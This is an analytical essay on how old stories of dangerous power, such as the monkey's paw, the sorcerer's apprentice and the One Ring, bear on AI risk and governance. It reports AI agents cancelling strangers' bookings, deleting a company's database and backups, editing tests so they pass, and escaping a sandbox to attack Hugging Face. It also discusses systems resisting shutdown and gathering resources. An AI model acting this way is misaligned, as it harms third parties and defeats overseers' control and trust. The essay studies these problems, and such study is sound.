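# Stories of dangerous power, from the One Ring to the monkey's paw, and their influence on AI risk policy

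## Which stories about dangerous power are told of AI, and what does each warn of?

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often explain themselves with old stories about a wish that comes true badly, a ring nobody can safely hold, or a creature that turns on its maker. The habit is older than the technology. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the harms AI could do to whole societies, says the danger appeared first in fiction and cites Samuel Butler in 1863 and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek in 1920, though Butler's piece was actually a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener gave their warnings decades later. Members of the public use such stories too. One of the metaphors they supplied for *From tools to thieves* (2025) is the genie from Aladdin, which "does what it is told".

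Three claims about a story's influence need separate evidence: that a politician quoted it, that it persuaded the public, and that public opinion then changed a law. Assessing any of them requires knowing what happens in the stories and what each implies people should do.

### Four terms

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour by training on a vast number of examples, so its developers never write out most of what it does. As a result, an AI system can be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, even without malice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, gives the example of a game-playing system that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin always lay in the same spot during training. When the researchers moved it, the system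 went to the old spot instead of the coin.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues include cases where people could regain control only at extreme cost. They report that experts disagree widely about the likelihood, with some finding such scenarios implausible and others taking even human extinction seriously. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but either can occur without the other, since people could easily switch off a misaligned system or order an obedient one to escape oversight.

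Superintelligence is a possible future AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, dangers and remedies stand out more than others. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, gives the example of calling AI development a "race", which draws attention to speed and away from safety. The effect of framing is easy to overstate. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI by the Institute for Law & AI, describes a 2011 experiment on metaphors for crime. Most participants who read of crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses. Those who read of it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures, but a smaller majority still preferred law and order.

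### Six families of story

For policy, it is more useful to sort the stories by where the harm comes from than by period or by whether they contain a machine.

In some stories, the danger comes from a wish granted to the letter. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, published in 1902, a soldier brings an English family a dried paw that grants three wishes. The father wishes for two hundred pounds and receives exactly that sum as compensation when machinery kills his son at work. His wife makes him wish their son alive again, and he apparently uses the last wish to send away whatever is knocking at the door. King Midas asks a god to let him turn all he touches to gold, and then cannot eat. Some genies also follow the wording of a wish and ignore its point. Wiener applied the monkey's paw to machines, and *AIs as Modern Genies*, a September 2026 essay by Schneier and Raghavan, applies all these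 stories to AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. The essay reports that one agent got its user into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations.

Some stories warn of a slightly different problem, a servant that does not stop. In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a magician's pupil enchants a broom to carry water but forgets the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, both halves go on carrying, and the house floods until the master returns. The apprentice got the water he wanted but had no way to end the job, which can happen however well a request is worded. In the legend of the golem of Prague, a rabbi shapes a man from clay to protect the Jewish community, and in many versions he has to take its life away again when it runs wild. Schneier and Raghavan count the broom and the golem as genies, as does AISafety.info, a website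 of introductory articles on AI risk. There is a case for that, since the apprentice could have asked for one tubful.

In the third family, a creature turns on its maker. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein gives life to a being and abandons it in disgust, and it takes revenge by killing his brother, his friend and his bride. In Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", a factory sells artificial workers, who revolt and kill nearly every human. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war against its makers and sends human-shaped machines to kill the survivors. Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, calls the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape human control "Frankenstein Syndrome". He thinks it distracts the public from the nearer problem of stupid machines.

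The Greek myth of Prometheus and Pandora warns against taking or opening what should be left alone. Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans, and Zeus chains him to a rock where an eagle eats his liver. To punish the humans as well, Zeus sends them Pandora, the first woman, with a jar (the "box" is a later mistranslation). When she opens it, every evil escapes and only hope stays inside. The warning is ambiguous because humanity also keeps the fire, and few readers wish Prometheus had left it with the gods. People who want to build a technology can therefore cite him as easily as people who want to forbid it.

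In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* (1954–55), the One Ring, which the tyrant Sauron forged to dominate others, corrupts whoever keeps it, including those who mean well. The wizard Gandalf therefore refuses it, and the heroes carry it to the fire where Sauron made it, the only fire that can destroy it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is among those who have mentioned the Ring when talking about AI.

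In the last group of stories, the danger is clear but the warning fails. Apollo gives the Trojan princess Cassandra the gift of prophecy, but when she rejects him, he curses her so that nobody will believe her. She foretells the fall of Troy to no effect. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy shouts "wolf" for fun until the villagers stop coming, so nobody helps him when a wolf does come.

| Family | Source of the harm | Who is to blame | Remedy implied |
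|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey's paw, Midas, genies | The gap between the words of a wish and its purpose | The wisher | Specify better |
| Sorcerer's apprentice, golem | A task with no end and no brake | Whoever started it without knowing how to stop it | Keep a way to stop it |
| Frankenstein, *R.U.R.*, *Terminator* | A made being with aims of its own | The maker | Take responsibility for what you make |
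| Pandora, Prometheus | The act of opening or taking | Whoever opens or takes | Do not build |
| The One Ring | Power itself, in anyone's hands | Anyone who claims it, for good ends or bad | Destroy it |
| Cassandra, the boy who cried wolf | A true alarm that nobody acts on | The listeners in Troy; the boy in the fable | Heed the alarm, and raise no false ones |

### Why the remedies conflict

A person cannot follow all of this advice at once. "Specify better" assumes that the monkey's paw is worth using. "Do not build" and "destroy it" are forms of relinquishment, which means deciding not to build or keep a technology, rather than controlling its use. On that view, better wording only helps people do what they should not be doing. A way to stop the machine can also be dangerous, depending on who controls it, which is Gandalf's concern. Frankenstein's duty to look after his creature conflicts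 with a duty to destroy it. The stories in the last row of the table also conflict with each other. The Trojans should have trusted Cassandra more, while the villagers had good reason to trust the boy who cried wolf less, and nobody who hears a new warning knows yet which of the two the speaker resembles.

Even one story can contain several of these remedies. In Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", the soldier throws the paw on the fire, and when the father snatches it out, the soldier says "Better let it burn". When the father is about to make a joke wish, the soldier gives in and tells him to "wish for something sensible". He recommends relinquishment first, with careful specification as a fallback. The holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to show that fate rules people's lives and that those who interfere with it come to grief. If he was right, no wording would have been safe. Blame is also hard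 to assign. It could fall on the holy man who set the trap, the soldier who kept the paw for years and took a little money for it, the father who wished, or the son's employer, whose agent brings the two hundred pounds and denies all liability. Someone who cites the paw to show that instructions to AI need care is using only one of at least three lessons in the story.

The stories suggest different responses to the same accident. Schneier and Raghavan describe an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April 2026, tried to work around it, and ended up deleting the company's database and all the backups. A manager thinking of Midas asks what the instructions left out and rewrites them. One thinking of Goethe's broom pays for an emergency stop and a backup the agent cannot reach. A lawyer thinking of Frankenstein asks who built the agent, who connected it to the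 database and who will pay. Someone thinking of Pandora says nobody should have given software that kind of access. (The Ring hardly applies, since nobody in the case was after power, and Cassandra applies only if a colleague had objected beforehand.) The company can both rewrite its instructions and buy a better backup, but it still has to choose whether to give the agent that access at all.

Schneier and Raghavan read nearly all of these tales as warnings against hubris, the belief that one can control the world by describing what one wants. This is a persuasive reading of Midas, but it is too general to guide action, because everyone in the table is guilty of some kind of hubris, yet the table lists six different remedies.

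*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes three camps in current debates about AI risk by the futures they describe. Those who fear an apocalypse call for alignment research and global containment. Those who see AI as a leap for civilisation say that regulation is premature and helps rival countries. A third camp, of critical scholars, rejects both futures and points to harms already under way, such as surveillance, the exploitation of workers and racial bias. The old stories fit this third camp's concerns poorly, because most of them put the danger in one object or creature, though *R.U.R.*, with its manufactured labourers, comes closest to those concerns.

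Choosing a story therefore means leaning towards a policy, though the policy preference may well come first. Somebody who already wants a ban will like the story of Pandora, and somebody who sells AI agents will prefer a story that blames the customer for wording the request badly.

### The analogy test, with Pandora's jar

AISafety.info advises readers to treat fictional AIs as illustrations and to avoid generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating story events as observations about the world. The advice is sound, but it does not help readers tell a good illustration from a bad one. LawAI offers questions for that purpose, including which features of AI a metaphor emphasises, which it hides, and what regulation it implies. A shorter version, which can be called the analogy test, is enough for stories. Its steps are to list what in the story corresponds to the real case, list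 what does not, and then check whether the conclusion still holds without the story.

Pandora's jar has a close modern counterpart in the publication of model weights, because what gets out cannot be put back. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download, run and alter the model. As Bengio and colleagues point out, taking a model off a website does nothing about the copies people already have. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes publication as having "no undo button". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The admission is notable because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open models itself.

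The rest of the myth fits less well. Pandora settles the fate of the world by opening one jar once, but developers release models one after another, and the models differ greatly in what they can do. *Beyond the Binary* finds so much variety among the ten most downloaded models that it argues against judging them as a single class. The jar's contents also escape by themselves, whereas Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest models takes a great deal of computing power and skill, which for now confines the worst misuse mainly to well-resourced groups.

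Unlike Pandora, developers also have some control over what goes into an open model, and they can test it before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for filtering training data and testing the most harm someone could do by retraining a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities. Pandora's jar held only evils, apart from hope, but open models also have benefits, such as letting outside researchers check a developer's claims and letting hospitals or banks keep sensitive data on their own machines.

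Even without the myth, there is good reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing its weights, because published weights can be copied and nobody can recall them. A ban on ever publishing weights needs a further claim about how dangerous a particular model is and how much its release adds to what people can already do, which specialists call marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. They also see a danger that is absent from the myth. A long series of releases, each of which adds an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a total that nobody would have accepted at the start.

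## Does the monkey's paw describe how AI systems go wrong?

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of communication and control in machines and living things), had compared machines to the monkey's paw by 1949. The New York Times had asked him for an essay on the coming machine age. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, which is dismissive of such warnings, reports that the editor rejected two drafts and then asked for the best of both, but Wiener declined. In the surviving draft, *The Machine Age* (1949), he cited Jacobs's tale along with the genies in bottles, and predicted that machines would do what people ask, whether or not people should have asked for it.

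In a passage of the same draft that Vice reproduces, Wiener expressed a different fear. He warned that any independence people give a learning machine may turn into defiance, and that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle. Such a genie has a will of its own, which a paw that grants wishes to the letter does not need. Wiener never quite separated the two ideas. His later examples of literal-minded magic include the fisherman's jinni from the *Arabian Nights*, even though in his retelling the jinni grants no wish and means to kill the man who freed it. But the argument he went on to develop is about machines that carry out instructions literally.

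### Wiener's argument about speed

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, counted it among the obvious truths of fairy tales that a djinnee found in a bottle had better stay there. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, made a more precise claim. He granted that people can perhaps eventually understand anything they build, but worried that they might understand it too late. A machine that works much faster than its operators can finish a task before they have worked out what it is doing, so their criticism comes when it no longer matters. He compared the operators to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react.

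An off switch does not solve this, because the operator also has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are healthy but send back no signals about the position of the limbs, so the patient cannot stand. The sorcerer's apprentice has a similar problem, because even if the right spell was somewhere in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it.

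Wiener's plainest example involves no magic and hardly any intelligence. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He is ruined because the damage builds up faster than he learns of it, which can happen even in a process as slow as this one.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The condition matters because an operator who can watch the work and step in may get by with a rough statement of the purpose. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener explained that people normally get what they want through feedback, by comparing partial results with their hopes and turning back when the two diverge, and that the danger grows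 when nobody can inspect the machine until it has finished. He wrote that he would hate to ride in an early self-steering car without a handle for taking over control. He also thought that "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, are useful only against dangers that somebody has already recognised.

His gravest example was nuclear war. Armies could not train a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to train it on war games. If the rules did not include the survival of one's own country as part of victory, the machine might choose a strategy that won under those rules but left the country destroyed.

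Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts-playing program was one of Wiener's examples of a learning machine, answered him in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). It has no will, and any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel was right that a machine needs no will, but the bottle factory can go wrong without one. His other claim, that a machine produces only what someone put into it, was already in doubt. Wiener reported that draughts programs could beat the people who wrote them after ten to twenty hours of play. The programmer had supplied the goal of winning, a fixed list of factors to consider and a method of adjusting the weight of each, but the machine learned the winning weights through play. Samuel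 could reply that the goal was still the programmer's. That is true, but Wiener worried that the programmer might supply the wrong goal and the machine would achieve it.

### Midas and the Outcome Pump

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this worry after King Midas, and many researchers now use the name. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, quotes him calling it "the old King Midas problem" when a robot pursues its objective brilliantly and destroys mankind because the objective was wrong. In the institute's own, smaller example, a household robot told to cook a high-protein dinner finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat.

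Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and Midas as one story in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The longer extract in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* includes a further premise, which the stories lack. He expected any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and gather resources, because both help with whatever task it has. The monkey's paw does neither, even when the soldier throws it on the fire.

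Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, analysed the wish in more detail. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and repeatedly resets time until an outcome specified by its user occurs. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and he cannot reach her. The device doesn't understand English, so he shows it her photograph and tells it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the building.

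The obvious fix is to forbid explosions, but then she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new clause rules out only one bad way of getting her out, and the user cannot list them all because most would never occur to a human rescuer. Besides her survival, he cares whether she has burns, whether the rescue terrifies her, and whether the dog or a passer-by dies during it. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality.

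That conclusion is too strong for most tasks. The essay itself opens by listing three kinds of genie: those that want what the wisher should want, those with which no wish is safe, and those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". People give incomplete instructions to systems like the third kind every day and come to little harm. A satnav told to find the quickest route, for example, only chooses among existing roads. The Outcome Pump is dangerous because it searches every physically possible future, so how far the essay applies to a given AI system depends on how widely that system searches and how much it can do.

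### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

A proxy objective is a measurable target that people train or tell a system to pursue in place of what they want. Simple arithmetic shows how pursuing one can do harm without any magic.

Suppose a town has 10 million pounds to divide between clinics and schools, with x million going to clinics and y million to schools, so that x + y = 10. Let the town's welfare be √x + √y. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the first million spent on schools does more good than the tenth. The best division is (5, 5), which gives a welfare of 4.47. Now suppose the town hands the budget to a system whose proxy objective counts only x. The system chooses (10, 0), and welfare falls to 3.16, about 29 per cent below the best. This is the lowest welfare possible when the whole budget is spent, tied with giving everything to schools.

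How the system reaches that result also matters. Suppose the town's clinics start with too little money, and the system moves the money gradually.

| Clinics, schools | Score on the proxy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8, 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9, 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10, 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table. Welfare rises with it at first, so a short trial would persuade the council that the system works. At a split of (9, 1), a small further transfer takes three times as much welfare from the schools as it gives the clinics, but it still raises the score. The loss also grows with the number of things the objective ignores. If ten services of the same kind shared the 10 million, the best division would give a welfare of 10, while maximizing a proxy that counted only one service would still give 3.16.

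Such cases fit Russell's general claim that when a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. In the town, n is 2 and k is 1, and the schools' budget goes to zero because the clinics can use the money. Russell was right to say "often", because the system would have no reason to touch the schools' budget if the schools and clinics did not compete for the same money. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that the claim is far from obvious when the objective asks only for an ordinary, plausible value of something rather than the highest or lowest possible value.

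*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when leaving something out of a machine's objective is certain to be harmful. It opens with Midas, whose wish it calls an incomplete representation of what he wanted. In the paper's model, people care about several features of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the machine's objective includes only some of them. The first theorem is that if the machine's work settles into a final state, every feature the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. The town's schools are an example. The paper notes that this result may not be bad, because much depends on how low the lowest value is.

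The paper's second theorem gives two conditions under which losses have no limit. First, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns tend to guarantee. Second, at least one neglected feature must be able to fall low enough. If both hold, optimising the incomplete objective will eventually reduce welfare to any given level, however low, and a better algorithm does not prevent this. The theorem does not apply to the town because a school budget cannot go below zero. Whether clean air or public trust has a tolerable lower limit is a factual question that mathematics cannot answer.

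The paper's example is a website that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but only the first is easy to measure. They tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement. Overall value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. This happens whichever two of the four features they choose.

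Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then consider two remedies. If the machine could leave every unmentioned feature exactly as it was, a gain on the proxy would be a real gain, but it would have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other remedy is for people to keep changing the objective. They tell the machine to pursue whatever they currently value most at the margin, look at the result, and revise. The town's council would count clinics until the budgets were equal and then stop. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react and does not hinder them from changing its objective. Their theorem therefore includes a condition like Wiener's demand for a handle in the car.

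The machine must also waste nothing, which means that it may run down a neglected feature only where doing so brings it closer to its target. This condition separates Midas from the monkey's paw. Without it, the machine might do enormous damage for a trivial gain, and the safest policy is to switch it off at once. Midas's gift loosely meets the condition, since his bread disappears because it becomes gold. The paw fails it, because a family could get two hundred pounds in many ways less terrible than the death of a son. The holy man made the paw to teach a lesson, so the soldier's advice to let it burn was sound. That advice applies to AI only if AI systems seek out harm as the paw seems to. If they are merely indifferent to whatever their objective omits, close supervision can be worth the trouble.

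### The cauldron that is never certainly full

Each of these objectives is to get as much as possible of something, but a more modest objective may not avoid the problem either. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to show this in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), a talk at Google. Like Mickey Mouse in Disney's *Fantasia*, he gives a broom the task of filling a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not.

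The score has a maximum of 1, which filling the cauldron once should reach. But a broom that calculates must act on its estimate of whether the cauldron is full, and it can never be certain. Suppose that after the first filling it puts the chance at 99 per cent, which gives an expected score of 0.99. Another bucket raises that to 0.999, and one more to 0.9999. The expected score never reaches 1, so more water always raises it, and the score includes no penalty for a wet floor. As Soares told Nautilus, the broom has no will of its own and does not rebel. It does its task too well, flooding the workshop to become slightly more certain that the cauldron is full.

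Subtracting 0.001 from the broom's score for every extra bucket fixes this simple case. The first extra bucket adds 0.009 to the expected score, so it is worth carrying. The second adds 0.0009, less than the penalty, so the broom stops. But the penalty applies only to buckets. If barring the door would keep anyone from emptying the cauldron, barring it would still raise the expected score without incurring a penalty. The same reasoning applies to a button that would suspend the broom mid-task, which is the next problem in Soares's talk.

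This argument assumes an ideal calculator, and present-day AI agents are not much like one. They routinely stop working, sometimes before they have finished. The cauldron story still shows that a small goal doesn't guarantee a small effort, and that someone has to build in the tendency to stop separately. How much this matters in practice depends on how hard training has pushed a system to raise its score.

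### Going after the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell distinguish harm to things a designer forgot to mention from reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its proxy objective in a way its designers did not want. The stories fit the first problem better. Midas gets real gold and the father in "The Monkey's Paw" gets real money, but each loses something he had not thought to protect. A system that hacks its reward may deliver nothing at all. Schneier and Raghavan give the hypothetical example of a coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and edits the tests instead, leaving the user without a working program.

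Reward hacking also makes the abilities of AI systems harder to measure. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating, and METR said the figures were not robust. Counting passes obtained by cheating as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. Both figures can be calculated correctly, but the first measures whether the model can satisfy the checker and the second whether it can do the work. The evaluator is in a similar position to the father in the story, because the model can deliver the passed test that was asked for without showing the ability the test was meant to measure.

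The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

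Accounts of the motive differ. Schneier and Raghavan write that the agents aimed to steal the answers to the test, which would make this an ordinary case of cheating on a very large scale. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. METR's account deserves more weight because it comes from an investigation, while Schneier and Raghavan's essay mentions the incident only briefly. Even so, a motive inferred from what the agents did and wrote is less certain than the break-in itself.

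If METR is right, the agents put their effort into learning what would count as success. The paw takes the father's words as they stand and supplies two hundred pounds, without trying to find out how anyone will check. A literal-minded agent would likewise have attended to the wording of its instructions. The agents' behaviour is closer to the more general problem that Russell and Wiener feared, a strong pull towards the measured target at the expense of everything the measurement leaves out, which here included another company's security.

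### Does the system know what its user meant?

Recent language models do not take requests as literally as the genie does. Ask one how to get an elderly woman out of a burning building, and it will not propose blowing the building up. The researcher Matthew Barnett based an argument on this observation in 2023. Yudkowsky and others had stressed how hard it would be to write down a function that ranks outcomes as people would rank them. Barnett argued that language models could already do much of this ranking. A developer can describe an outcome to a model, ask how good it is, and get an answer about as sensible as most people would give. The developer could then use that judgement as the objective, instead of something crude such as distance from the building.

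Barnett claimed that one part of the problem, stating what people want in a form a machine can use, had turned out easier than the parable suggests. Retellings often make his claim sound broader, but he did not say that a model which understands human values will act on them, or that nothing difficult remains. The evidence favours him on the narrower point, since nobody today would try to rescue the mother by specifying her distance from the centre of the building.

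Yudkowsky answers, in a May 2024 note at the head of the essay, that the parable was always about how much a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could predict or understand. A confidence trickster understands exactly what his victims hope for, and this helps him deceive them. A machine could likewise understand a user's intention perfectly but treat it as a fact about the world rather than a goal. Even if developers had a system that evaluated outcomes flawlessly, they would still have to make another system pursue the outcomes it rated well.

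Barnett is talking about writing the objective down and Yudkowsky about getting a system to adopt it, so their positions are easier to reconcile than the tone of the dispute suggests. They do disagree about how much writing the objective down helps with getting a system to adopt it. On this point, the town's budget illustrates a weakness in Barnett's proposal, which is that a model's rating of an outcome is also a proxy. If another system searches hard enough for highly rated outcomes, it may find some that the model rates highly and people would not. Such cases are rarer and harder to find with a good rating model than with a crude measure, which is a real gain, but nobody has shown that a hard search would fail to find them.

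Schneier and Raghavan take a third position, that AI has not yet learned to infer the unstated context of a request, the caveats that no ordinary person would need to hear. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what its user meant. This would be useful because it would catch failures that a count of completed tasks misses, but it would not reveal their cause. The agent that cancelled strangers' gym bookings may have failed to infer that its user would object, or it may have been fully able to infer this and gone ahead anyway.

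A simple check would help tell these apart. Before the agent acts, someone could ask it (or a copy of it) whether the user would approve of cancelling other people's reservations. If it says yes, Schneier and Raghavan are right about that agent, and better instructions or more context might fix the problem. If it says no and a copy then cancels them anyway, the agent understood what the user wanted, and longer instructions may not help much. The cases in the essay don't include such a check, so they don't settle the dispute with Barnett. Both kinds of failure probably occur, and which is more common may change as models improve.

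### The part of the fable that survives

The monkey's paw partly describes how AI systems go wrong. In both cases, the stated target differs from what people want, and the harm is a by-product of achieving the target. This part of the analogy is sound, and the evidence for it does not depend on Jacobs's story. The budget example involves no magic, and the agents of July 2026 did real damage to a third party during a test.

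The image of a servant that takes words too literally describes AI failures less well. Current language models can usually infer what people mean, and when they go wrong, it is often because of what training rewarded. The fable also assumes that the servant pursues the wish it was given, but AI systems don't always pursue the goal they were given. The coin-collecting system that Bengio and colleagues describe pursued the wrong goal even though nobody had worded its goal badly, whereas the paw always acts on the wish that was made.

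Wording requests more carefully, the obvious moral, is therefore only part of the remedy. It did little for the user of the Outcome Pump. Wiener recommended being able to watch the wish come true gradually and stop it halfway, which the father in the story could not do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposed remedy, revising the objective, depends on the same ability. AI developers have it when they test a system on copies and in small trials before they trust it with anything that matters, provided that the trial is long enough to get past the stage at which the proxy and the real goal rise together.

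The father had two wishes left and could revise his request, but this did him no good because his son was already dead. Revising a request helps only when the damage can be undone. For the company whose agent deleted its database in April 2026, the loss of the backups was the worse part of the accident.

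## What does the One Ring say about who should control AI?

Even if developers solved the problem of the monkey's paw and built an AI system that always did what its owner meant, it would still matter who the owner was. Tolkien's One Ring is relevant to that question because the Ring becomes more dangerous as its owner gets better at using it.

### Why nobody in the novel can keep the Ring

In *The Lord of the Rings*, Sauron's opponents hold a council to decide what to do with his lost Ring. Boromir, a soldier whose city lies close to the enemy, wants to use it against him. The elf-lord Elrond and the wizard Gandalf reply that anyone strong enough to defeat Sauron with the Ring would become another Sauron. Hiding it would only delay the problem. As Tolkien Gateway's *One Ring* recounts, Prince Isildur cut the Ring from Sauron's finger in an earlier war and kept it instead of destroying it.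 He then lost it in a river, where it lay for more than two thousand years until somebody found it. The council therefore sends Frodo, a hobbit (one of a small and unambitious people), to throw the Ring into the fire of Mount Doom, in Sauron's country.

At the edge of the fire, Frodo cannot destroy the Ring and claims it for himself. The quest succeeds only because Gollum, an earlier owner whom the Ring has ruined, attacks him, seizes it and falls in. Frodo's earlier mercy towards Gollum therefore saved the quest. Tolkien explained the ending to a reader in his *Letter to Eileen Elgar, September 1963*, which the Tolkien Estate has published. He wrote that nobody could have resisted the Ring's pressure at that moment, and that Frodo was incapable of destroying it voluntarily. He did not count this as a moral failure, since Frodo had used up all his strength.

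In the letter, Tolkien also considers what better people than Sauron would have done with the Ring. Elrond or the elf-queen Galadriel would have built an empire, with obedient generals and engines of war, until they could overthrow Sauron by force. Gandalf might have beaten him face to face, but Tolkien thought the result would have been "far worse than Sauron". Gandalf would have kept ruling for his subjects' good, guided by his own great wisdom, and would have become self-righteous. According to Tolkien Gateway's summary of the letter, Gandalf would have made good itself detestable.

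Gandalf would therefore have been dangerous because his subjects could not refuse what he wanted for them, not because of his aims. Tolkien had made a similar point in a 1951 letter to the publisher Milton Waldman, now a preface to *The Silmarillion*. He traced the worst evil in his tales to "the desire to benefit the world", when the benefactor acts in haste and by his own plans. The shorter text in the Tolkien Estate's *Letter to Milton Waldman, publisher, 1951* calls the Ring a symbol of "the will to mere power". It also treats machines and magic as closely related, since people use both to carry out their will more quickly.

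The Ring does not stand for any particular invention, and Tolkien disliked allegory. According to the summary in El Anillo Único's *Carta 186*, when a reader asked, he said the book was not about atomic power. If it had any theme about power, he said, it was giving power up, since people need not do something just because they can.

Tolkien once described how the story would have gone as an allegory of his own time. In the *Foreword to the Second Edition*, which first appeared in 1965, he wrote that if the Second World War had shaped the plot, Sauron's enemies would have seized and used the Ring, enslaved Sauron and occupied his fortress. The rival wizard Saruman, having failed to get the Ring, would have found the missing pieces of his research in Sauron's country and made a Great Ring for himself. The hobbits would not have survived long, even as slaves.

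This rejected wartime plot resembles the AI industry more than the novel does, because a competitor's research leads to a second Ring. In the novel, nobody can make another, so destroying the first one ends the danger.

### How people apply the Ring to AI

Some people who worry about AI compare the Ring to a single project that gets so far ahead that it could impose its will on everyone else. They think the technology could do a great deal of good and do not consider it evil. They object that everyone else would need that project's permission to live as they choose, which would be wrong even if the project were kind, much as slavery is wrong under a kind master. They concede that a single project might be the least bad option, because competing projects may find it harder to agree on safety. They mainly want anyone who chooses a single project to recognise what other people would lose.

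Others use the Ring as an accusation. At the TED conference in 2025, TED's head, Chris Anderson, showed Sam Altman a picture of the Ring and raised Elon Musk's charge that it had corrupted Altman. When Altman asked for examples, Anderson cited OpenAI's move away from its non-profit structure. Altman replied that he had changed gradually over the years but did not feel different.

A year later, after an attack on his home, Altman used the image himself in a blog post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human intelligence. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reports that he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". He said the Ring was the all-consuming idea of "being the one to control AGI", not AGI itself. His remedy, quoted in The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's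 home*, was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". He wanted individuals to gain more power and the democratic system to stay in control.

Altman's reading is close to Tolkien's, since both men place the danger in a wish for power. It is also convenient for the head of an AI company. If the Ring were AGI, the lesson would be to stop building it, but if the Ring is only an attitude, he can give up the attitude and keep building. PC Gamer asks why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim is to democratise the technology. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* remarks that Altman excels at persuading people that he is on their side. These remarks don't show that he is insincere, but they are reasons to look at what each proposed response would change, whatever the proposer's motives.

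### Holding it first

Boromir argues that somebody will use the Ring, so his own side should. Many developers can make the same argument about AI, and a respectable version of it is that a careful team with a comfortable lead has time to take precautions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when every team reasons this way. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

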